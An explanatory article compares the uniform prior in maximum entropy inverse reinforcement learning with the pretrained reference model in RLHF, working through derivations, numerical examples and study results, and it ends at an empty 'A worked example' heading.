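# Uniform priors in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and pretrained reference models in RLHF

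## Background: learning rewards from behaviour and from comparisons

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways of training a machine to behave well when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. The first infers a numerical reward from examples of what a competent person does, such as the recorded routes of taxi drivers. The second infers the reward from people's judgements about which of several outputs is best, and became widely known through its use in training ChatGPT. Both describe good behaviour as a starting distribution over possible actions, reweighted so that probability grows exponentially with reward. The starting distribution is uniform in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, whereas in RLHF it is a language model already trained on a large body of text.

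### States, actions, rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts repeatedly in an environment and receives a numerical reward for what happens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the vocabulary with a thermostat. The state is the current room temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

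Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines an optimal policy as one that maximises the expected sum of rewards over the whole run, so a good action may bring no immediate reward. For example, turning on the heater in a very cold room brings no reward for the first few minutes but is still the right thing to do. An action's Q-value includes these delayed rewards, because it is the expected sum of rewards if the agent takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. Many problems also use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

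Text generation fits the same scheme. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or a fragment of one) as the action. From the state "The color of the sky", the action "is" leads to "The color of the sky is", and the action "blue" then completes the sentence. This environment is much simpler than a heated room, because appending a given token to a given text always has the same result. A language model is already a policy, because it gives a probability to every possible next token.

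RLHF usually uses a coarser description, in which the prompt x is the state, the whole response y is a single action, and one reward arrives at the end. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so it is the same under both descriptions, but "uniform" means something different in each. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a policy that gives every next token the same probability makes any particular three-token response 50,000 times less likely than any particular two-token one, whereas a policy that is uniform over responses gives them the same probability.

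The rules of Go determine who wins, but no rule of the environment scores a summary or a piece of advice. Sun and van der Schaar treat this missing reward as the central difficulty of training language models by reinforcement learning. Researchers therefore have to learn the reward from human data.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), two for when the whole policy is known and one for the more realistic case of a finite set of observed runs. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a car that has to merge into a congested motorway. Writing a reward by hand that balances matching speed with keeping a safe distance ahead and behind takes a lot of trial and error,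 but recordings of drivers on entry ramps are easy to obtain, so the learner looks for the reward that best explains the recordings.

Simple imitation would copy the drivers' actions without learning a reward. The argument for learning a reward is that it carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, point out that a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy unusable while the preferences behind it stay the same.

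Inverse reinforcement learning is ill-posed because many rewards explain the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three reasons. First, a constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Second, multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which behaviour is optimal. Third, the observed behaviour may be optimal under two substantively different rewards. For example, a driver who always makes room for a merging car might care about safety or about keeping traffic moving, and it may never be possible to tell which from footage of entry ramps alone.

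In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat each kind of data as a function of the true reward. If two rewards produce identical data, even infinitely many observations cannot distinguish them. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. If it is needed only to find an optimal policy, and every reward that fits the data leads to the same one, then any of those rewards will do.

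Potential shaping is one harmless ambiguity in the reward, and it will be useful later. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from a state s to the next state s′, where Φ is any function that gives a number to each state and is zero for finished states. The set of optimal policies stays the same. For text with γ = 1, this is because each intermediate Φ is added once and subtracted once as the response grows. Only −Φ(prompt) remains, so the total reward of every response to that prompt shifts by the same amount.

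When an expert always takes the best action, we can learn from the data which action is best but not by how much. An imperfect expert who takes better actions more often is more informative, because we can infer the size of the difference from how often each action is taken. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) use an imperfect expert of this kind, whose objective includes a bonus for randomness, and characterise all the rewards compatible with a given policy. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning makes the same assumption, that the expert takes each action with probability proportional to its exponentiated Q-value.

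### Inferring a reward from comparisons

Demonstrations of good writing are expensive, and most people find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an excellent one, so RLHF makes use of such comparisons. The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), in which OpenAI researchers used it to turn the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

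The first step, supervised fine-tuning, was plain imitation. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and training on a set of about 13,000 prompts raised the probability that GPT-3 gave to the tokens of those answers. In the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the outcomes of these comparisons by giving each response a single number. The third step was reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts with no human labels. The fine-tuned model generated a response, the reward model scored it, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm shifted probability towards responses with high scores.

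Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty to this third step to limit overoptimization, in which training keeps raising the learned reward while true quality falls. For every token, they subtracted from the reward an amount proportional to the log-ratio of the new policy's probability to the supervised model's. The supervised model is therefore both the starting point for this training and its reference model, π_ref.

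Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained with this recipe to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Developers now use longer recipes, and Lambert describes RLHF as one component of "post-training", alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

To turn comparisons into numbers, the second step relies on the Bradley-Terry model. Write y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other, with rewards r_w and r_l. The model sets

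p(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have rewards of 3 and 2, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is σ(1) = 0.73. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training minimises −log σ(r_w − r_l), which is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred response one point higher and 1.31 when it scores it one point lower. A probabilistic model makes sense because human judgements are noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and each labeller chose independently according to the formula, this rate would correspond to a reward difference of about 1.6.

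The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 103 and 102 give exactly the same prediction as 3 and 2. Because each comparison involves two responses to one prompt, the comparisons determine reward differences within a prompt, but a different constant can be added for every prompt. Potential shaping leaves the same freedom to shift rewards by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the overall level by convention, and shifted the reward so that the contractors' own demonstrations scored zero on average.

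Sun and van der Schaar classify fitting a reward model to comparisons as inverse reinforcement learning, because it infers an objective from human data. Lambert agrees that the high-level problem is the same but notes that the implementations differ so much that people often treat the two as separate fields. The kind of data does not determine the starting distribution. For example, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, combine a reward learned from demonstrations with RLHF's penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. They train a simple classifier on eight features of a response, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length, to tell demonstrations from the model's own samples. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that a response is a demonstration, and reinforcement learning then maximises this reward under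 the penalty.

GPT-5.1, rather than human experts, wrote the 4,000 "expert" demonstrations in the main experiment. Supervised fine-tuning on these gave a small model (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct) a win rate of 79.0% against its original version, with ties excluded and another language model as judge. Adding the learned reward after fine-tuning raised the win rate to 85.8%. The same procedure without fine-tuning reached only 72.1%. The gap suggests that the starting model matters a good deal, although the fine-tuned starting model had also received extra training on the demonstrations.

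### Entropy, KL divergence and the common form

One quantity describes how spread out a policy is, and another describes how far it is from a second policy. Suppose that only the words "blue", "grey" and "green" can follow "The color of the sky is", and that a policy P gives them probabilities 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

Entropy is minus the expected log-probability, H(P) = −Σ P(y) log P(y). With natural logarithms, P has entropy 1.04. The maximum for three outcomes is log 3 = 1.10, which only the uniform distribution reaches. A policy that always produces "blue" has entropy zero.

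KL divergence is the expected log-ratio of two distributions, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), with the expectation taken under P. Let Q be a language model that gives "blue", "grey" and "green" probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Their terms in the sum are −0.17, 0 and 0.40, so the divergence is 0.23. The term for "green" is large because P gives the word five times as much probability as Q does. KL divergence also depends on the order of the distributions, and KL(Q‖P) is 0.16. If Q gave "green" zero probability, KL(P‖Q) would be infinite, so a policy penalised for its KL divergence from Q could never produce the word.

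The divergence of P from the uniform distribution U is log 3 − H(P) = 0.06. For any number n of outcomes, the divergence from uniform is log n − H(P). An entropy bonus is therefore equivalent, up to a constant, to a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution.

Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that pretraining by next-token prediction also minimises a KL divergence, from the distribution of the training text to the model. A pretrained model therefore approximates what people write, good and bad. RLHF uses this model, usually after fine-tuning, in place of U.

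Both methods lead to a policy of one form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π₀ is the prior policy, which π equals when all rewards are equal. The positive number β controls the weight given to π₀ relative to the reward, and a larger β keeps π closer to π₀. The partition function Z(x) is a sum over all responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. When the agent acts step by step, a version of the Q-value replaces r. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy does not depend on this constant, which comparisons cannot determine.

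Suppose now that "grey" earns a reward of 1, the other two words earn 0, and β = 1.

| Next word | Reward | Uniform prior | Policy from uniform prior | Language model prior | Policy from language model prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| grey | 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| green | 0 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

In both cases the reward multiplies the odds of "grey" against every other word by e, about 2.7. It does not change the odds between "blue" and "green", so the two words remain equally likely under the uniform prior and keep their original odds of 14 to 1 under the language model.

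A uniform π₀ is easy to overlook because it has the same value for every response and so cancels against Z(x). In deriving direct preference optimization (DPO), Sun and van der Schaar write the optimal policy as the exponentiated reward divided by Z(x), with no reference model. Lambert's version also multiplies by π_ref. As the table shows, the two formulas give different policies for the same reward.

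The difference between a uniform prior and a language model prior matters in practice because some methods for training on comparisons, including SimPO and ORPO, never evaluate a reference model. In these methods, whatever π_ref contributes to RLHF must either come from another source or be absent.

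## The uniform prior in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning grew out of a study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to infer from recorded trips how drivers weigh time, safety, fuel and other costs, and to predict the route of a new trip. Many probability distributions over routes fit the recordings equally well. They chose the most spread-out one, and the uniform prior comes from this choice.

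### From matching features to a distribution over routes

Each route ζ has a list of features f(ζ). In the taxi study these were 22 counts, such as the miles of motorway and the number of hard left turns. The reward of a route is the weighted sum θ·f(ζ), where the weights θ are unknown. If the learner's routes have the same average features as the drivers' routes, both earn the same average reward, whatever the true weights are. This condition is feature matching:

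Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃,

where f̃ is the average feature list of the recorded routes.

Feature matching alone does not determine P. If drivers average one left turn per trip, the learner could make exactly one on every trip, or none on half of the trips and two on the other half. Ziebart and colleagues therefore looked for the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match. To find it, we attach a multiplier to each constraint and maximise

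−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) + θ·(Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + η(Σ P(ζ) − 1).

The last term makes the probabilities add up to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) is zero, so −log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + η = 0. The log-probability of a route is therefore θ·f(ζ) plus a constant, which gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ).

The multipliers θ, introduced as penalties for missing the feature averages, act as reward weights. The exponential form follows from maximising entropy under constraints on averages, so it requires no separate assumption about how drivers think.

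We learn the weights by increasing the log-likelihood of the recorded routes. Its gradient is f̃ minus the average features under the current P. If the recorded routes contain more motorway on average than the model's routes, the weight on motorway goes up. Learning stops when the two averages are equal.

When θ is zero, every exponential is 1 and every complete route has the same probability, so the method's prior is uniform over complete routes. The equivalent for language is a uniform prior over responses.

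### Soft Q-values and causal entropy

A driver chooses one turn at a time without knowing whether the next lights will be red. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) adapted the method to this kind of uncertainty. They maximise causal entropy, which adds up the entropy of each action given only what the agent knows when it acts.

The entropy of the whole trajectory is a poor substitute for causal entropy when outcomes are random. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that trajectory entropy equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the environment's transitions. Maximising trajectory entropy would therefore reward an agent for taking actions with unpredictable results.

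The optimal policy for expected reward plus causal entropy can be worked out backwards from the last step. At that step only the immediate reward r(s,a) matters, so by the derivation above the policy is proportional to exp(r(s,a)). The logarithm of its normaliser, V(s) = log Σ exp(r(s,a)), is the highest total of expected reward and entropy that the agent can reach from s. One step earlier, the agent receives r(s,a) and arrives in a state worth V(s′). Repeating the argument gives the soft Bellman equations:

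Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), summing over actions a

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

Q is the soft Q-value, which is the reward of an action plus the later rewards and entropy bonuses of acting optimally afterwards. The log-sum-exp in the second equation is a softened maximum, and replacing it with the maximum of Q would give the ordinary equations for optimal behaviour. For two actions with Q-values of 3 and 0, the log-sum-exp is 3.05, and for two actions with Q-values of 3, it is 3.69. The extra 0.69 is log 2, the entropy of choosing between the two actions with equal probability.

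When the environment is deterministic and γ = 1, the two versions agree. Each step contributes Q − V = r + V(next state) − V(current state) to the log-probability of a trajectory. The values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving the total reward minus V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This gives the trajectory distribution from 2008, with partition function Z = exp(V(s₀)). Text generation is a deterministic environment, so either version works for a language model.

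The versions can differ greatly in a random environment. In an example from Gleave and Toyer, an agent can take a safe two-step path to a goal worth 1, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal in one step half of the time and otherwise leads to a state worth −100. The 2008 paper's approximation for random environments multiplies each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of its random outcomes. The successful shortcut therefore keeps half of its weight, while the failed one has almost no weight. With a discount factor of 0.2, the successful shortcut receives 53% of the probability, even though the agent cannot control whether the shortcut succeeds. The causal-entropy policy almost never takes the shortcut, because the shortcut's soft Q-value is the average of the two outcomes, −49.5.

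### The argument for assuming nothing more

The usual argument for a uniform prior is that a learner should assume nothing beyond the data. Any other distribution with the right feature averages would favour some routes for reasons that the features do not contain. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) describes the aim as matching the relevant measures of behaviour while otherwise being "as uncertain as possible".

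A result that Ziebart and colleagues proved in 2010 supports this aim. The maximum causal entropy distribution has the lowest worst-case log-loss of all predictors when an adversary may choose any behaviour with the observed feature averages. A predictor's log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened.

Suppose there are three routes and no data. A uniform predictor has a loss of log 3 = 1.10 whichever route the driver takes. A predictor that gives the routes probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 has a loss of 0.69 if the driver takes the first route but 1.39 if the driver takes either of the others, so its worst-case loss is higher than the uniform predictor's.

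The guarantee is most useful to someone who knows nothing except the feature averages. Someone who also knows that most drivers avoid a certain bridge will make better predictions on average, although they could do worse for a driver who uses it. For text, we know much more than feature averages. Almost all random strings of tokens are gibberish, and a pretrained model gives them very little probability.

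The entropy term also gives every possible action some probability, so the learner can treat an expert's lapses as random mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues tested this in 2010 on a simulated helicopter, using five imperfect hovering flights of 100 time steps each. No reward makes flights like these optimal, and a method that looked for one produced a poor controller. The reward learned with maximum causal entropy produced a controller that outperformed the demonstrations under the true cost. This comparison supports a model in which experts make random errors, but it does not test whether the errors should be uniform, since a policy built on a non-uniform prior with full support would also allow for mistakes.

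### Uniform over responses and uniform over tokens

Anyone who accepts the argument for a uniform prior must still decide what it should be uniform over. Ziebart and colleagues illustrated the problem in 2008 with three equally good routes from A to B. One road leads directly to B, and another leads to a fork where two routes continue to B. Their model gives each route a probability of 1/3, whereas a driver who chose at random at every junction would take the direct road half the time and each of the other two routes a quarter of the time.

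If routes correspond to responses and turns to tokens, the first driver is uniform over responses and the second is uniform over tokens. Soft Q-values let the first driver choose one turn at a time and still make all three routes equally likely. Suppose every route has total reward R. The direct road has a soft Q-value of R, while the road to the fork has R + log 2 because it leads to two of the three routes. The first driver therefore takes the road to the fork twice as often as the direct road.

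An older model, which Ziebart and colleagues used for comparison, makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its ordinary Q-value. For a driver, the Q-value is the reward of the best route that begins with that action, so the number of routes beyond the fork makes no difference. When the routes have equal rewards, this model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Ziebart and colleagues considered this a defect, because two equally good routes can have different probabilities and the best route may not be the most probable.

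"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compared the models on GPS recordings of 25 taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and the test set contained 7,403 trips. The most likely route under the maximum entropy model shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route on average, compared with 77.3% for the action-based model and 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route. The average log-probability of a recorded route was −6.85 under the maximum entropy model and −7.91 under the action-based model, so the maximum entropy model typically made the driver's route almost three times as probable.

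This is good evidence for comparing whole routes, at least on a road network, but the study's prior was not uniform over all routes. To save computation and limit loops, Ziebart and colleagues considered only a fixed class of "reasonably good paths". They treated these paths as equally likely and gave every other route a prior probability of zero. Their choice of class therefore built a good deal of knowledge about driving into the prior.

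Later work makes the prior visible in the formula. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints*, start from an objective that rewards a policy and penalises its KL divergence from a reference policy. They obtain maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning by replacing the reference policy with a uniform distribution. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are more specific about what this distribution covers. They write the model as

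p(τ) = q(τ) · exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where τ is a trajectory, R(τ) is its total reward and q(τ) is the product of the probabilities with which the environment starts and moves from state to state. They prove that p has the smallest KL divergence from q among all distributions that match the features. The agent's own choices do not appear in q. When every action has a certain result and the starting state is fixed, q(τ) is 1 for every possible trajectory, and minimising the divergence from q is the same as maximising entropy.

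*Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) had already included a policy in the prior. Its method minimises the KL divergence from the trajectory distribution of a baseline policy π_b, so the prior becomes q(τ) · Π π_b(a|s), where the product runs over the steps of the trajectory. The solution therefore has the same form as the KL-penalised optimum in RLHF, with π_b in place of the reference model.

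In a test on a 50-by-50 grid with ten demonstrations, the relative entropy method recovered a reward similar to the expert's, while a maximum entropy method failed to learn that the goal was valuable. Boularias and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to an inaccurate model of the environment, which the maximum entropy method had to estimate and the relative entropy method did not need. The result therefore does not show that either prior was better.

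Snoswell and colleagues point out that a uniform baseline policy turns the relative entropy method back into the maximum entropy method only if all trajectories have the same length. When every state offers |A| actions, a uniform baseline multiplies the weight of a trajectory with T steps by (1/|A|)^T. If T is the same for every trajectory, this factor is a constant and cancels against Z. If T varies, each additional step divides the trajectory's weight by |A|. The difference did not arise for Boularias and colleagues, who fixed the length in advance, but it can arise with sentences and car journeys, which vary in length.

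### Why length matters

As before, the entropy of a single choice among |A| actions is log|A| minus its KL divergence from uniform. Adding up the steps gives

causal entropy = log|A| × (expected number of steps) − (total KL divergence from the token-uniform policy).

An entropy bonus is therefore equivalent to a penalty for moving away from the token-uniform policy plus a constant reward of log|A| per step. This constant does not affect the policy if all trajectories have the same length, but otherwise it favors longer ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, log|A| is 10.8. Under a token-uniform prior, a response that is one token longer therefore needs 10.8 more units of reward to be equally probable, while under a response-uniform prior it needs no extra reward.

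A miniature language has two words, "ba" and "du", and a stop token. At each step the policy can write either word or stop, but it has to stop after writing two words. No response earns any reward.

| Words in the response | Number of responses | Total probability, uniform over responses | Total probability, uniform over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

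There are seven responses, so the response-uniform policy stops immediately with a probability of only 1/7. Three responses begin with "ba", so that word has a soft Q-value of log 3 and a probability of 3/7. In general, when rewards are zero and actions have deterministic results, V(s) is the logarithm of the number of ways to continue from s, and the policy takes each action with probability proportional to the number of continuations that follow it.

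The two priors differ more as the maximum length grows. If the limit is ten words, half of all possible responses have exactly ten words, so the response-uniform policy generates a ten-word response half of the time, while the token-uniform policy does so 1.7% of the time. If there is no limit, the token-uniform policy generates two words on average, but no response-uniform policy exists, because infinitely many responses cannot have equal probabilities that add up to one.

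Giving every word a negative reward does not necessarily make the partition function finite. With a two-word vocabulary, there are 2ⁿ responses of n words, and if each word has a reward of −c, each of these responses has weight exp(−cn). The sum of the weights over all lengths is finite only when c is greater than log 2, or about 0.69. When c is 0.5, the partition function still diverges because the number of responses grows faster than their weights shrink.

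Ziebart and colleagues noticed this in their original paper, where they remark that the partition function can fail to converge for trajectories of unlimited length that end in a state with no further reward, even when the rewards of all states are negative. They add that if the demonstrations end after finitely many steps, the reward weights that maximise entropy must make the partition function converge. So a learner that observes finished journeys has to infer a penalty per step that is large enough to explain why the journeys end.

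In the taxi study, the fitted reward included a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, as well as penalties for distance and turns. Ziebart and colleagues say that it helps to penalise routes made up of many short roads. A learned reward can therefore penalise the number of steps as well as what the driver dislikes about the roads. The penalty doesn't show how serious the convergence problem would have been without the list of routes, because the researchers had already removed many loops from that list.

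Discounting also makes the sum finite, because it reduces the weight of later entropy as well as later reward. Gleave and Toyer note that problems without a time limit need discounting. In the miniature language with no length limit and γ = 0.9, the soft Bellman equations give V = 6.94 before each word. The policy stops with probability about 0.001 at each step, so it writes roughly 1,000 words on average, even though no word gives any reward.

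A learned reward for text usually scores the finished response and doesn't subtract 10.8 for each token. Using it with a response-uniform prior therefore requires a limit on length, and most of the possible responses would be near that limit. A prior whose probabilities add up to one, such as a token-uniform policy or a language model that always eventually stops, avoids divergence as long as rewards have an upper bound. Some preference-training methods, including SimPO, instead account for length by dividing a response's log-probability by its number of tokens.

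### Dependence on how the options are listed

The main objection to a uniform prior is that it depends on how the options are listed. In a well-known example from transport research, a commuter likes the car and the bus equally and takes each half of the time. The bus company then paints half of its red buses blue. The commuter does not care about colour, but there are now three options with equal rewards. A uniform prior gives each of them a probability of 1/3, so the repainting lowers the predicted use of the car from 1/2 to 1/3.

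With a prior of 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each colour of bus, equal rewards leave the prior unchanged, so the probability of taking the car stays at 1/2. A learner could get the same probabilities from the uniform prior by lowering the reward of each bus by log 2, but those rewards would wrongly suggest that the commuter dislikes buses.

The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out this problem in 1960, long before maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning existed. He was criticizing a general rule for choice probabilities that includes the exponential formula as a special case. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, explain that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is mathematically equivalent to dynamic discrete choice, a standard econometric model of repeated decisions. Econometricians assume that a person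 always takes the best option, but that each option's value includes a random part that the researcher cannot see and that is independent of the others. Under this assumption, painting half of the buses blue gives the bus a second independent chance of being the best option, even though a commuter who is in the mood for a red bus would be just as happy with a blue one.

The same thing happens with text. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, "yes" and "no", and the list of possible responses contains 999 wordings of "yes" and one of "no". A response-uniform prior gives "yes" a probability of 99.9%, and "no" would need 6.9 more units of reward to be equally likely. A token-uniform prior still depends on a list, in this case the list of tokens, because it makes a word far less likely if the tokeniser happens to split it in two.

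Counting similar options separately can be reasonable. In the three-route example, assigning each route a probability of 1/3 is reasonable if the two routes beyond the fork pass through different parts of the city, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 is more plausible if they only go around opposite sides of a small roundabout. The prior therefore has to account for how similar the options are.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a way to do this for the movements of people and robots. They build on a rule from economics in which a person first chooses an attribute, such as "bus", and then one of the options that have it. Since movements vary continuously, they replace shared attributes with a measure of similarity between features. The probability of a trajectory becomes proportional to

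exp(reward) / (total similarity to all trajectories, including itself).

If identical options have a similarity of 1 and different options have a similarity of 0, the car has a total of 1 and each bus has a total of 2. The weights are therefore 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which give probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The method amounts to a non-uniform prior that gives less weight to trajectories that are similar to many others.

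An online study tested the idea with 80 participants, three of whom failed an attention check. One group chose between two equally short paths around an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. If the extra paths counted as fully separate options, 23% should have gone left, while the similarity model again predicted 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, which differed significantly from the first prediction but not from the second. However, this group had only 37 people, and 41% lies between the two predictions, so the extra paths may have had a small effect.

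The method did not do better in every test. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm by hand, then checked how much the inferred preferences changed with the random sample of alternative movements used in the calculation. In a task where the arm had to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop, inferences from one person's demonstration were more stable with the similarity model for samples of up to 100 alternatives, and about equally stable with both models for 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the ordinary exponential model was more stable. The true preferences were unknown, so we cannot judge from stability which model was more accurate. The method also requires someone to choose the features that define similarity, and the right choice for a set of sentences would be far from obvious.

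Some choice of this kind is unavoidable when actions are continuous, because the actions cannot be counted. Suppose a driver takes between one and two hours to cover 60 kilometres, so the average speed is between 30 and 60 kilometres per hour. The probability of averaging more than 45 is 1/2 if speed is uniformly distributed, but 1/3 if travel time is, since the driver has to arrive within an hour and 20 minutes.

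For continuous actions, Ziebart and colleagues replace the sum in V(s) with an integral over the action variable, which treats intervals of equal width in the engineer's chosen variable as equally likely. Edwin Jaynes, who introduced the principle of maximum entropy in 1957, later concluded that the continuous version needs an explicit base measure m, a function that specifies how much weight each region has before any data arrive. The quantity to maximise is then −∫ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) dx, which gives the same answer in every unit as long as m is converted along with p. If m integrates to one, this quantity is minus the KL divergence of p from m, so m is a prior that somebody has to choose.

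## The pretrained reference model in RLHF

RLHF uses a pretrained language model as its prior, which largely avoids the uniform prior's problems with gibberish and unlimited length. This prior also depends less on how we list the options, because different wordings of an answer split its probability, whereas under a uniform prior each wording adds to it. However, the trained policy inherits the reference model's faults, and the KL penalty protects only against responses that are very unlikely under the reference model.

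### From KL control to GPT-2

The idea of a reference model is older than large language models. In KL control, which Emanuel Todorov worked on in 2007, an agent maximises its reward while staying close to a prior policy. Natasha Jaques and colleagues applied KL control to sequence generation in *Sequence Tutor* (2016). They first trained a model to predict the next item in a sequence, then used it as the prior policy for a second model, which learned to maximise a reward minus its KL divergence from the first.

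*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) combined this objective with a reward learned from human choices. The model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, continued book excerpts in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. After it was trained on 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred its cheerful continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases, and its descriptive ones in 86%.

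Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy's output close to text on which the reward model is accurate. It also defines part of the task, because the labellers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A uniform prior could provide the entropy bonus but not the other two.

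The strength β is hard to set in advance because two runs with the same β can end at very different distances from the reference. In some experiments, the researchers therefore chose a target KL divergence and changed β by up to 2% at a time to reach it. The target was 10 nats in the cheerful task and 6 nats in the descriptive one (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms).

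### Deriving the tilted reference

For a single prompt x, the objective is

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation is over responses y from the policy π. Writing out the KL divergence gives

E[r(x,y) − β log π(y|x) + β log π_ref(y|x)].

We can take out a factor of −β and combine the reward with the reference:

−β·E[log π(y|x) − log(π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β))].

The product inside the last logarithm is positive but does not generally add up to one. Dividing it by its sum over all responses, Z(x), turns it into a probability distribution, the tilted reference:

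π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The logarithm of the product is therefore log π*(y|x) + log Z(x), and the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*).

The policy does not affect the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the tilted reference is the unique optimum. As β shrinks towards zero, the tilted reference concentrates on the responses with the highest reward.

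### One token at a time

A language model chooses tokens, so we also need the optimal probability of each token. Let s be the prompt plus the text so far. Under the tilted reference, the probability of a next token a is the total weight of all responses that continue s with a, divided by the total weight of all responses that continue s. If the only reward arrives at the end, we can express these totals with the value

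V(s) = β log E_ref[exp(r(x,y)/β) | s],

where the expectation is over the ways in which the reference would finish the text. Let Q(s,a) be the value of the text after adding a. The ratio of the two totals is then

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s)·exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β),

and V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s)·exp(Q(s,a)/β). If there are also rewards for individual tokens, Q includes them.

These are the soft Bellman equations with two changes, the scale β and the factor π_ref(a|s). The factor π_ref(a|s) removes the response-uniform prior's bias toward tokens with many possible continuations. When all rewards are zero, the policy now equals the reference, and V(s) is zero for every s because the reference's probabilities add up to one.

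The value can differ from the average reward. Suppose β = 1 and the reference begins its response with "Yes" or "No" equally often. Responses beginning with "No" always have a reward of 1, while under the reference those beginning with "Yes" have a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. The average reward is 1 in both cases, but V is 1.43 after "Yes" and 1 after "No", so the optimal policy begins with "Yes" 61% of the time. It chooses "Yes" more often than the reference does because it also gives more probability to the better continuations that follow.

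The KL divergence for a whole response equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Penalizing the divergence at every token, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, therefore penalizes the divergence for the whole response.

### A worked example

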